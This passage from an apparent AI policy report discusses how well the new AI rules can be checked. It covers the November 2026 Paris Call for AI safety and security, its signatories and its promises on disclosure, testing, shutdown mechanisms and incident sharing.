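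*International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new EU and California rules would affect companies' practices or actual risks. Ten months later, the evidence consists mostly of information requests, one lawsuit under older laws and Zhu's small comparison. The software record suggests that companies will change their published documents first, as device makers did with their disclosure policies when the UK law took effect. It also suggests that rules work best where somebody can check every case, as GitHub did with its login requirement. AI regulators can easily check whether a company has a framework, but they cannot yet easily check what happens during training.

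### The Paris Call

Governments and companies are still writing new voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026 France hosted the signing of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

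Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. All signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

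The text sets no deadline for these promises and, as Stanciuc notes, no shared limits on risk. An auditor could check the disclosure promise from public documents. The independent testing promise lets a company decide when testing is appropriate. The shutdown promise is the most specific, but only the company can see whether its mechanism works. The matched forecasts above suggest that the chance of finding public evidence is about 63% for disclosure, which companies already practise, and about 19% for shutdown mechanisms.

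Three of the six Frontier Model Forum members (Amazon, Google and Meta) are not on the Paris Call's list of signatories. The Call therefore cannot guarantee a protection that depends on all the leading developers, even if every signatory keeps its promises.

No assessment of compliance appears to have come out by early December, less than a month after the signing. Five of the nine companies the Dutch government lists as signatories had also signed the earlier Seoul commitments. Four of them (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published the promised safety framework by December 2025, but Mistral had not.
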